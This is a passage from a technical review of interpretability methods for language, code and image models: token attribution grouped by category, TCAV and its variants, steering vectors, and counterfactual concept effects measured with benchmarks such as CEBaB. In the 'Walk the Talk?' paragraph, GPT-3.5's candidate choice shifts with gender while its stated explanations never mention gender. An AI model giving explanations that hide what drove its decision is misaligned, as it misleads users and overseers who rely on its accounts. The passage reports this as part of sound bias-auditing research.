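Palacio and colleagues also ran a survey, with 37 usable responses from developers and researchers. Participants saw five Python completions and five Java tests and marked the tokens they thought were responsible for a given prediction. They then rated CodeQ's explanations.

The researchers compared the human choices with CodeQ's using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.074 for Python and 0.306 for the Java tests. If each set had ten tokens, they would share one or two for Python and four or five for Java. Two people who each pick ten tokens at random from 100 will share one on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. The researchers don't report a chance level like this, so it's hard to say whether 0.074 reflects any agreement beyond chance.

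Low overlap could mean that the model works differently from a programmer, which is how Palacio and colleagues interpret it. But they explicitly assume that CodeQ identifies the model's reasons correctly. If it didn't, the overlap would be low even for a model that used exactly the tokens a programmer would. The human choices aren't a reliable standard either, because people may mark what would justify an "else" rather than what made the model write it.

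Participants mostly reacted favourably to the explanations. Between 78% and 79% found them informative, though only 52% to 59% found the diagrams easy to read. About 54% agreed with the Python rationales and 62% with the Java ones, and 81% thought CodeQ could help to infer causal relationships between a model's input and output. These figures measure opinions, and nobody had established that the explanations were correct. All participants also saw the same samples, so no separate group judged ungrouped tokens. Without such a group, the study cannot show that the categories were the reason participants found the explanations informative.

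### Causal effects by syntactic category

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to go beyond counting with do_code, a method presented in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023). It mostly groups the model's predictions instead of its inputs. For Java, it sorts them by keyword into categories such as loops, operators and "blocks" (mainly brackets and semicolons). It then tests whether a change, such as fixing a bug in the input, causes the model to predict a category better or worse. The models were small ones of that period, including versions of GPT-2 that the researchers trained on Java.

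The method tries to separate causes from coincidences. Suppose that buggy programs tend to be longer, and that the model does worse on long programs. Bugs will then seem to harm the model even if they make no difference. If t is the treatment (say, fixed code), Y the model's performance and z a common cause such as length, do_code estimates

P(Y | do(t)) = Σ P(Y | t, z) P(z), summed over all values of z

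This weights each length by how common it is overall, whereas an ordinary comparison would weight it by how common it is among fixed programs. The average treatment effect is the difference in expected performance between the two treatments.

For GPT-2, the distributions of the prediction error on buggy and fixed code were 0.67 apart, on a scale where 1 means that they don't overlap. After the adjustment, the estimated effect was only −0.0002. Palacio and colleagues took this as proof of confounding, and the number of word pieces in a program did correlate strongly with the error, at 0.88. But 0.67 and −0.0002 are on different scales. Two groups whose averages differ by only 0.001 can be almost entirely separate if each has hardly any spread. The effect of bugs may be tiny, but going from 0.67 to −0.0002 doesn't show that confounding was the reason.

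The results for network depth are more doubtful. The number of layers in GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.725 with the probability of correct "blocks" tokens, but the researchers estimated an effect of 0.018, which they called close to zero. If that is the effect of one extra layer, as is usual in a linear regression, increasing the layers from 6 to 24 would raise the probability by 0.32. The researchers suggested the size of the test programs as a possible confounder, but the size of a test program can't influence how many layers the network has.

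The estimates can also depend on the assumed causal diagram. For pairs of programs that differed only in details such as names and layout, one estimation method gave an effect on the error between 0.56 and 0.87, while another gave an effect below 0.002.

One of the experiments includes a control that CodeQ lacks. The researchers hid all tokens of one grammatical type in Python methods, had CodeBERT (an early model for code) fill them in, and compared the syntax tree of the result with that of the original. As a control, they hid about as many tokens at random, so a category had no advantage just from being common. For the types they reported, hiding random tokens lowered Jaccard similarity by 0.03 to 0.17 more than hiding tokens of a single type.

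Palacio and colleagues concluded that CodeBERT doesn't fully capture the structure of code, but their results could equally support the opposite conclusion. If someone hides the "if" in a Python condition, the remaining colon and indentation make it easy to guess. A model that knows the grammar would restore the "if", leaving the syntax tree intact. So when hiding a grammatical category does less damage, the model may have learned that category.

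### Clustering first and naming afterwards

Both methods start from categories that people or parsers have already defined. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) instead group tokens first and name the groups afterward, using a method called CoCoA. They passed 30,000 code snippets through CodeBERT and two other models and recorded the activation for each token. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then grouped similar activations into 350 clusters.

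Clustering can group tokens that the parser has no common category for. One cluster contained "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow", which all perform mathematical operations. Another contained "def" and "function", which introduce a function in Python and JavaScript respectively. Clustering can also separate different uses of the same token. The symbol "<" may compare two numbers, enclose a type or open a block of PHP, and it has different neighbours in each use.

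For the syntactic names, Sharma and colleagues compared each cluster Cₑ with each grammatical category C_h. A cluster counts as aligned with a category if

|Cₑ ∩ C_h| / |Cₑ| ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold such as 90%. In CodeBERT's last layer, 328 of the 350 clusters passed at that threshold. This sounds impressive, but the base-rate problem returns. If most tokens are identifiers, many clusters will consist mostly of identifiers whatever the model has learned. (The researchers did leave out the most frequent tokens, such as "int" and ";", because these dominated the clusters.) The 328 clusters also shared just 36 labels, or about nine clusters to a label. Whatever distinguishes those nine from each other, the label doesn't express it.

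The formula divides by the size of the cluster, so a small cluster of identifiers passes even if it contains a tiny fraction of all identifiers. Alignment therefore shows that a cluster is fairly pure, but not that the model groups the whole category together.

Sharma and colleagues asked a large language model to give the clusters semantic labels, then condensed the 1,724 raw labels into 43 tags. An early prompt that left out the surrounding code led the model to make mistakes, such as calling "<" an opening bracket where it marked a type constraint. After they improved the prompt, a reviewer preferred the model's semantic tags to those of student annotators in 83.2% of cases, but its syntactic labels in only 38.4%. Some clusters were hard to name, and 21 of them were labeled "Unclear Behavioral Role".

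The researchers also tested whether clusters survive edits meant to preserve a program's meaning. Their sensitivity index is 1 minus the average Jaccard similarity between the clusters before and after the edit. It averaged 0.288, with about 0.33 for renaming variables and up to 0.47 for reordering statements. They consider this robust. But renaming variables still lowered the average overlap to about two thirds, even though it doesn't change what a program does. Running K-means again from a different starting point would show how much of that drop is noise from the clustering itself.

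Clusters of activations are evidence that a model encodes a concept, but not that it relies on it. To connect clusters with the output, Sharma and colleagues trained CodeBERT to recognise programming languages, scored each token's influence with integrated gradients, and looked up the clusters of the highest-scoring tokens. A cluster can show what kind of "<" the model was processing. But the score measures the influence of the token rather than the cluster, and nobody changed the cluster to see whether the prediction changed.

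Three annotators then judged whether the cluster helped to identify the language. They thought the token alone was enough in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster provided the missing information in another 37.0%. Their agreement was moderate. However, they saw a language model's explanation of the cluster, including its assessment of whether the cluster helped, which may have swayed them. They also judged what would help a person recognise the language, which may differ from what CodeBERT used.

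### What the categories leave out

Grouping is useful for finding patterns that people would miss when examining one output at a time. For example, a count of categories could show that the "if" behind an "else" came from the English description in thousands of cases. If corrected for how common each category is, such counts could also be compared between prompts and between models. However, the counts summarise the token scores, so any flaws in the scores carry over.

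Named categories also omit differences between the tokens they group together. In "total += price" and "total −= price", the tokens have the same grammatical roles, but one program adds the price to the total and the other subtracts it. One model's output might depend on which operator appears, while another's depends only on whether an operator is present. Both could rely on the operator equally often, and CodeQ would then give them identical tables.

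More data wouldn't help, because the tokens in every additional program would be grouped into the same thirty categories. Finer categories would separate "+=" from "−=", but not a "+=" that updates the right variable from one that updates the wrong variable. Testing whether a model distinguishes those two cases requires changing what the program does and observing the model's output.

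## How is sensitivity to a concept measured inside a network?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, is the best-known method that starts with a concept. Token scores, whether grouped or not, start with the pieces of the input. TCAV works on a trained network without retraining it, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the labels the network learned.

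### From examples to a score

To find out whether a classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and counterexamples, usually random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It computes w · a + b for an activation a and answers "striped" if the result is positive. The vector w is the normal of the boundary between the two answers, which means that it is perpendicular to it. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
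4. For each zebra photograph x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v. Here h gives the raw score for "zebra", before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
5. Count the photographs for which S(x) is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

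By the chain rule, a token gradient uses the same ∇h(a) as step 4 but a different direction. A CAV summarises how two sets of inputs differ, and there may be no single-token edit that moves the activation in that direction. For example, replacing "dull" with "gripping" in a film review makes it more positive, but also changes the style and the words that are likely to follow.

An invented sentiment model has only two activations. For each of four reviews, the table lists the gradient of the model's "positive" score and that score's sensitivity to the concept "good acting" under two slightly different CAVs.

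| Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.55, 0.835) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| (1, −0.7) | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

With the first CAV, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The second CAV is only 3.5 degrees from the first, but the last sensitivity changes sign and the score falls to 0.5, which suggests no consistent effect.

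The effect of a word swap can also differ in sign from the concept sensitivity. Suppose changing one word in the first review moves the activation by (0.2, 0.8), about 23 degrees away from the first CAV. The output then changes by roughly 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.4, while the sensitivity to "good acting" is +0.4.

The score also depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. If every input in a class had a sensitivity of 0.001, the class would get the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead, but the share of positive signs became the standard measure.

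### Testing against chance

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. A meaningless CAV should be as likely to raise the output as lower it, so its TCAV score should average about 0.5 over many runs. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a result only if a two-sided t-test rejects an average of 0.5. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but they discarded it because it failed this test.

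Later researchers have varied the details. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs per concept instead of hundreds of runs. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They replaced the t-test with a rank test because the scores clearly didn't follow a normal distribution. This is unsurprising, because each score is the share of inputs whose derivative along the CAV is positive. If the upper part of the network is nearly linear, for example, ∇h(a) is nearly the same for every input, so almost all the signs agree and each run gives a score close to 0 or 1.

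A statistically significant result can still be small. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, the standard error is about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would be highly significant. The test also accounts only for error from the choice of counterexamples, because every run uses the same concept examples. If all the photographs for "CEO" contain ties, all 500 CAVs will reflect ties, and the test will not detect this.

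Scores for classes to which a concept should be irrelevant give further evidence. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports scores for the concept "dog" across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The scores were clearly positive for the dog breeds and close to 50% for most other classes, but they depended heavily on the layer.

### Borderline inputs and α-TCAV

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew. They saw this with image, tabular and text data, and with models that combine images and text. The text models were SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a version of BERT.

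They attribute it largely to borderline inputs such as the fourth review. Suppose its true sensitivity is 0.04 and estimates made with 100 counterexamples have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.08. The sign is then positive in 69% of runs. With 1,600 counterexamples, the standard deviation falls to 0.02 and the sign is positive in 98% of runs. But if the true sensitivity is exactly 0, the sign is positive in about half of runs, however many counterexamples there are. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s.

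Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue for changing the score instead. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function:

α-TCAV = average of Φ(α S(x)) over the inputs in the class

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 0 as z decreases and 1 as z increases. A sensitivity near zero therefore counts as about half a vote, and α controls how quickly the vote approaches 0 or 1 as the sensitivity moves away from zero. The results for the four reviews are as follows.

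| Score | CAV (0.6, 0.8) | CAV (0.55, 0.835) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| α = 10 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Standard TCAV (α → ∞) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At α = 1, the fourth review's vote moves from 0.52 to 0.49 instead of from 1 to 0, and the small rotation of the CAV lowers the total by 0.03 instead of 0.25. However, a low α pulls every score towards 0.5, including those of concepts with a real effect. At α = 0, every score would be exactly 0.5, so the method would be stable but couldn't show which concepts have an effect.

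Schnoor and colleagues therefore tie α to the uncertainty in the CAV. For each input they estimate τ, the standard deviation of its sensitivity over new samples of examples, and set α = 1/τ. The vote then equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior expectation about the sign. For the fourth review this is Φ(0.04/0.08) = 0.69, so the vote now reflects uncertainty that is lost when only the sign is used. Another setting, α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), moves votes closer to 0.5 and gives the same average score as s separate runs. It needs only one CAV, and in their mathematical model its variance is about a third lower.

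The experiments used photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 40 to 400 examples per CAV, redrawn 250 times in each setting. The less decisive version had the lowest variance and closely matched the average of five separate runs. Standard TCAV consistently varied the most. The smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts.

The researchers also checked whether the votes were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of inputs with a vote of 0.7 should have a positive sensitivity. The true signs are unknown, so they used signs from reference CAVs based on separate data. When the reference compared all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it, the version with α = 1/τ did best. But some attributes are much more common in certain species, so that reference may partly represent species. When the reference compared birds within each species, the less decisive version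 was generally more accurate. Good calibration here means agreement with a chosen reference direction, and smoothing can't correct a direction that represents the wrong thing.

### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts, such as "brown hair" and "black hair", often have similar CAVs, so sensitivity to either may be sensitivity to hair in general. Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, for which the classifier separates examples of one concept from examples of the other rather than from random images.

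In tests with TCAV, two widely used image networks were sensitive to red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. They were also sensitive to the concept "female" for aprons and to race for ping-pong balls, although neither gender nor race was among their labels. TCAV identified "arms" as more important for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. Earlier pictures generated from such a network had also shown an arm holding the dumbbell.

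A relative score depends on both concepts, so a high score can come mostly from the second one. Some researchers compute a CAV as the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples. In that case, before any rescaling, the sensitivity to "striped rather than dotted" is the sensitivity to "striped" minus the sensitivity to "dotted". If these are 0.1 and −0.5, the relative sensitivity is 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from dots lowering the output.

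Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye, from level 0 to level 4. At level 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high scores. At level 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level, and it often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. The TCAV result matches the network's errors, which makes it plausible that the aneurysms caused them, but showing this would require changing the aneurysms.

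### An experiment with captioned pictures

Testing TCAV requires a network whose reliance on a concept is known from another source. Kim and colleagues trained such networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. In one version of the training set, the caption always matched the picture. In others, they replaced some captions with random words, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. A network trained on these pictures could learn to recognise the object, the caption or both.

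The experiment used four networks, each trained on pictures with a different share of random captions and then tested on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant that a network could classify pictures from the object alone, and low accuracy suggested that it had relied on the caption. For TCAV, pictures from each class defined the image concept, and captions surrounded by shuffled pixels defined the caption concept.

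For cabs, both the test without captions and the TCAV scores indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the image concept rose with it. This is good evidence that TCAV can track a change in what a network learned, although it comes from only a few small, artificial cases.

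The ground truth is also approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A network that uses both the image and the caption may do well without captions and still change its answer when someone writes "cucumber" on a picture of a cab. Testing the networks on misleading captions would measure how often this happens.

They then asked 50 people to judge the same question from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with high attribution scores. Each participant saw maps for one network, made with two methods, including integrated gradients. For each class and method, they looked at four images and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

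This shows that people misread the maps, but the maps may still contain the information. The caption occupies a known part of the picture, so one could add up the attribution scores inside it and compare the total with that for the rest of the picture. That would be a fairer comparison with TCAV, which also produces a number. But this method wouldn't work for the many concepts that have no fixed location, such as "striped" or "female".

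### Which attributes affect a speaking-test score?

The accuracy of the classifier that produces a CAV shows how well the network encodes the concept, which is enough for some applications. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used probes on four language models to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news articles. The probes outscored the models' own yes-or-no answers in all twelve comparisons. Because the goal was to measure the text, it didn't matter whether the models used the information the probes detected.

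In an audit for bias, however, the difference is crucial. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) studies two networks that grade spoken English from 0 to 6. One uses BERT and receives only a transcript. The other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also receives the recording. A grader should respond to a speaker's proficiency but not to their gender or first language.

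Because the output is a number rather than a class, Labroo and colleagues average 1 − cos θ over the speakers instead of counting signs, where θ is the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the score. A value of 1 means that a small step along the CAV has no effect on the score. Below 1, the step raises the score, and above 1 it lowers it. The table shows some of their results for 1,657 speakers, from a late BERT layer and an earlier Whisper layer. Chance accuracy is 50%.

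| Concept | Grader | Classifier accuracy | Cosine measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least elementary level (A2) | BERT | 87.4% | 0.46 |
| At least elementary level (A2) | Whisper | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| First language Dutch | BERT | 65.6% | 0.52 |
| First language Dutch | Whisper | 88.5% | 0.96 |
| First language Gujarati | BERT | 66.4% | 1.10 |
| First language Gujarati | Whisper | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| Female | BERT | 51.8% | 1.11 |
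| Female | Whisper | 85.0% | 1.02 |

Whisper's activations contain far more information about gender and first language than BERT's, which makes sense because Whisper receives the voice. But Whisper's score hardly changes with these attributes. BERT encodes "Dutch" less clearly, yet its score rises steeply as its activations move in the "Dutch" direction. Someone who looked only at the classifier accuracies would therefore wrongly suspect that Whisper's score is the one more affected by whether a speaker is Dutch.

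The Dutch speakers in the data were 0.82 points better on average, so the BERT result doesn't prove bias. A CAV trained on them may partly represent proficiency. Comparing Dutch speakers with others of the same level would help separate proficiency from language background.

Classifier accuracy may also be inflated because Labroo and colleagues measured it on the same speakers they had used for training. The Whisper layer has 2,048 numbers per speaker, more than the number of speakers, so a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of them. The researchers constrained the classifier with a penalty on large weights, but some of the 85% accuracy for gender may still come from overfitting. Testing it on new speakers would show how much.

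The cosine measure is also hard to compare between layers of different sizes. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.22 for the 20-dimensional BERT layer and 0.02 for the Whisper layer. BERT's 1.11 for gender could therefore easily be chance, especially since the classifier is barely better than guessing. By the same rough measure, the results for Dutch are about two typical deviations from 1 in both graders, while Whisper's result for proficiency stands out at about eight. Comparing each CAV with CAVs from random groups of speakers, as TCAV does, would make results easier to compare between layers.

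Labroo and colleagues also trained CAVs on the output of a sparse autoencoder, hoping to find cleaner directions. The concepts became easier to read, but the measured sensitivity mostly shrank, although for Dutch in the BERT layer it rose from 0.52 to 0.92. The autoencoder had learned to reconstruct activations, which did not require it to preserve the directions that affect the score.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

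TCAV uses the direction that best detects a concept, which can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Suppose a concept raises the first of two activation numbers by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both numbers also vary for unrelated reasons, with a correlation of 0.9. A good classifier subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first to cancel the shared noise, so its normal points along (1, −0.9).

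Now suppose that the output is minus the second number. Its gradient is (0, −1), and its sensitivity along the classifier's normal is 0.9 before scaling. The TCAV score would be 1, the maximum, even though the concept never affects the output. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), and the sensitivity along that direction is correctly 0.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a range of directions between a noise-cancelling classifier and the plain difference of averages. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or positive sentiment, and how strongly adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour. To compare the directions fairly, they scaled each addition so that all of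 them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for changing behaviour were closer to the difference of averages than the best directions for detection were.

Sadeghi and Becker calculated their classifiers with a formula and noted that their results don't directly apply to trained classifiers. Wenkmann and Garreau found that common ways of computing CAVs gave very similar vectors in their experiments, so the problem may often be smaller than in the example. But the difference of averages is also faster to compute and at least as stable for the same computing time, so it is the better default for measuring sensitivity. The difference still includes whatever else differs between the two sets of examples.

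### Small steps and large changes

A derivative gives the slope only at the current activation, and the slope can change a short distance away, as it does for 1 − ReLU(1 − x). So even if the CAV is correct, a clearly positive sensitivity doesn't show that adding a lot of the concept would raise the output.

In a language model, the initial slope can badly mispredict the effect of a large push, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. For example, the next token might be "good" with probability 0.20, "superb" with 0.01 and "table" with 0.79. A push of strength α along a "praise" direction adds α to the raw score of "good", 2α to that of "superb" and nothing to that of "table". The probability of "good" initially rises by about 0.16 per unit of α. It reaches 0.53 at α = 2, but at α = 5 it is only 0.12, lower than at the start, because "superb" now has most of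 the probability. Extending the initial slope to α = 5 would have predicted 0.98.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as steering toward a concept gets stronger. Only the tokens most strongly associated with the concept keep getting more likely. The probabilities of unrelated tokens peak earlier than those of related ones. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory.

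One remedy is to take larger steps along the concept direction and record how the output changes. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) did this with an image network, moving its activations along the concept direction and passing them through the rest of the network. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) do the same with language models in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They start from Kim and colleagues' formula, but move each activation to eleven points between the two extremes of a concept, such as "masculine" and "feminine", and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope of that line is an average over the whole range and can hide a rise followed by a fall, so it helps to look at the eleven outputs as well.

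In one test, the models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were a bad credit risk. Changing the stated gender from male to female lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of "bad" by 0.7 percentage points. The slope of that probability along the gender direction was −5.1 points per unit, and a direction from a different dataset gave −4.8. The edit and the slope are on somewhat different scales, since the full range from masculine to feminine is two units, but the slope still suggests a much stronger dependence on gender.

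Changing activations might also affect how the model uses the rest of an application. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the output came from factors such as credit history and savings. For the most important factors, this share changed by at most 0.01.

The method was less consistent in a simulated court case, where the models decided whether to convict a defendant based on one quoted remark. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, one direction for race gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points and another gave 4.6. The two directions came from different layers and had different scales. Both sensitivities were positive, meaning that moving towards "black" raised the conviction rate, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

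These pushes may also have moved the activations further than any real application would. To test this, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender in the loan applications with first names. With names that are almost exclusively male or female, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B was −4.3 points, close to the result from pushing the activations. When they also included names for which up to 10% of bearers are of the other sex, the gap shrank to −1.3 points. The strong dependence on gender therefore occurs with real inputs too, but mainly with those that signal gender most clearly.

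## How is a concept's effect measured by rewriting the input?

Researchers can change a concept in the input and run the whole model on both the original and the changed version. This tests the concept's effect more directly than moving activations along a concept direction. It also needs no access to the activations, so it works for models that people can only query online.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, and the model chose A in 26% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose A in 70% of trials. The swap raised A's share by 44 percentage points, although the model's explanations never mentioned gender.

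The second question is a counterfactual of the first. If f stands for the whole model, the estimated effect of the concept on a text x with counterfactual x′ is the finite difference

individual effect = f(x′) − f(x)

For a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the effect is a list of the changes in probability, one per class. For a chatbot that samples its answers, researchers have to estimate f from repeated runs, as in the nurse example.

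Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the average over many inputs:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent. The expression do(C = 1) means setting the concept to 1 in every input, rather than selecting the inputs where it is already 1.

The average also depends on which inputs are included. Suppose mentioning friendly service raises a model's output only if the review also praises the food, and most reviews that mention friendly service do praise the food. Removing friendly service from the reviews that mention it will then change the output more, on average, than adding it to the others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, recommend deciding which of these averages answers the question being asked.

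### Why comparing groups misleads

Restaurants with good service often have good food too. Comparing reviews that praise the service with reviews that criticise it is easier than rewriting reviews, but it can mix the effect of service with the effect of food. In this invented example, a model predicts star ratings for 100 reviews of each kind.

| Review | Predicted stars | Reviews praising the service | Reviews criticising the service |
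|---|---|---|---|
| Good food, good service | 4.5 | 80 | 0 |
| Bad food, good service | 2.0 | 20 | 0 |
| Good food, bad service | 4.0 | 0 | 20 |
| Bad food, bad service | 1.5 | 0 | 80 |
| **Average prediction** | | **4.0** | **2.0** |

The two groups differ by 2 stars, but better service adds only 0.5 stars, whether the food is good or bad. The other 1.5 stars come from the food, and a model that ignored service would still show that 1.5-star gap. Collecting more reviews wouldn't help, because food and service would be correlated in those too.

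A counterfactual pair avoids the problem by keeping the food the same. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Rewriting the review so that the waiter is friendly and the lobster is still excellent raises the invented model's prediction from 4.0 to 4.5, which is the correct effect.

The food is a confounder, like program length in the earlier example of buggy code. Confounding can also distort TCAV scores. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its output. The causal concept effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum. The researchers suspect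 that the correlation caused the high score. The vector for "green" may have partly represented "vertical", just as the one for Dutch speakers may have partly represented proficiency.

### What should change along with the concept

When one concept causes another, a rewrite that changes the first can either keep the second fixed or let it change too. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, discuss a patient who writes to a doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. The direct effect of the cough on a diagnosis model is the change in output when the text describes a milder cough and the same sore throat. The total effect also includes the change in output from any improvement in the sore throat that the milder cough would cause.

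In this example the sore throat is a mediator, because part of the cough's effect passes through it. The lost sense of taste comes from the same disease as the cough but isn't caused by the cough, so it has to stay fixed in either case.

The direct effect shows whether the model relies on the cough itself. If the model used only the sore throat, the cough's direct effect would be zero, but its total effect could be large.

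### Where counterfactuals come from

People can rewrite a text by hand. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to change one aspect of a restaurant review, but some edits changed more than that. In one pair labelled as differing in ambiance, the writer "hated" the afternoon in one version and "loved" it in the other, which changes the opinion of the whole visit. In another case, a worker changed a "HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which added the noise but also removed the mention of the hotel. Pairs of workers given the same task also wrote different texts. In 176 such cases, most of the ratings that other people gave the two versions differed by at most one star.

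Language models rewrite texts much faster, but they also tend to tidy up the writing. In a study of reward models, which score chatbot answers during training, Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when asked to change only the sentiment. Rewrites can also be incomplete. In one film review, GPT-4o changed "worst movie" to "best movie" but kept the remark that the writer had given the film a 2 instead of a 1.

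RATE rewrites the input twice to cancel out unintended changes, such as fixed typos. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for positive sentiment and 2 points for clean spelling. A negative answer full of typos scores 0. Its positive rewrite has no typos and scores 3, so the effect of sentiment appears to be 3. The language model then rewrites that version to be negative again. This second rewrite scores 2 because the typos are still gone. The difference between the two rewrites is 1, the correct effect of sentiment.

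Reber and colleagues proved that this works on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the concept. For example, the effect of length will not cancel out if the language model makes positive answers longer and negative ones shorter.

Another option is to discard bad rewrites. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses language models as judges to remove edits that change several things at once. It also removes unstable results, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit to the prompt.

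Matching uses an existing text instead of rewriting the original. To estimate the effect of friendly service on the lobster review, one looks for a review that praises the service and agrees with the original on food, ambiance and noise. Gat and colleagues give the example "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". This text is natural, but its dish, writer and style are different, and any of these could affect the output. Averaging over several matches reduces the random part of this error but doesn't remove differences that regularly accompany the concept.

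The last option is to generate both texts from an explicit causal model, a set of equations that specifies which concepts influence which. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differed in one concept, but warned that it could learn the same confounding as the classifier and draw cars whenever asked for bicycles. For text, a language model can turn the concept values into sentences, but it may change the wording in ways not covered by the equations.

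### CEBaB: reviews rewritten by people

Abraham and colleagues expanded 2,299 restaurant reviews to 15,089 texts by editing them. Each edit made one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unknown. Five people labelled the aspects in every text, and five rated the text from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit.

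People also rated the edited reviews, which lets researchers compare a concept's effect on a model with its effect on human readers. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT model's prediction by 1.90. The same change for service raised the human rating by 0.98 stars and BERT's prediction by 1.42, about 45% more. Abraham and colleagues still consider the two sets of effects well aligned.

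The main purpose of CEBaB was to test explanation methods. Each method had to predict how a given edit would change a model's output, without seeing the edited review, and the researchers compared the prediction with the actual change. They tested TCAV; ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among concepts as Shapley values do; the plain comparison of groups; a linear model fitted to the concept labels; and CausaLM and INLP, which remove a concept from the network's representation.

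A simple baseline did better than nearly all the other methods. It picked a random review to which a classifier had assigned the desired aspect labels and used the model's output for that review. Only the linear model and INLP matched the baseline on any of the three error measures.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was somewhat uneven. The baseline and the linear model used predicted labels for all four aspects and information about which change to predict. TCAV had neither, and it estimates the effect of a tiny step rather than of turning a bad meal into a good one. The result is therefore weak evidence against TCAV as a measure of local sensitivity, but much better evidence that TCAV can't substitute for changing the concept itself.

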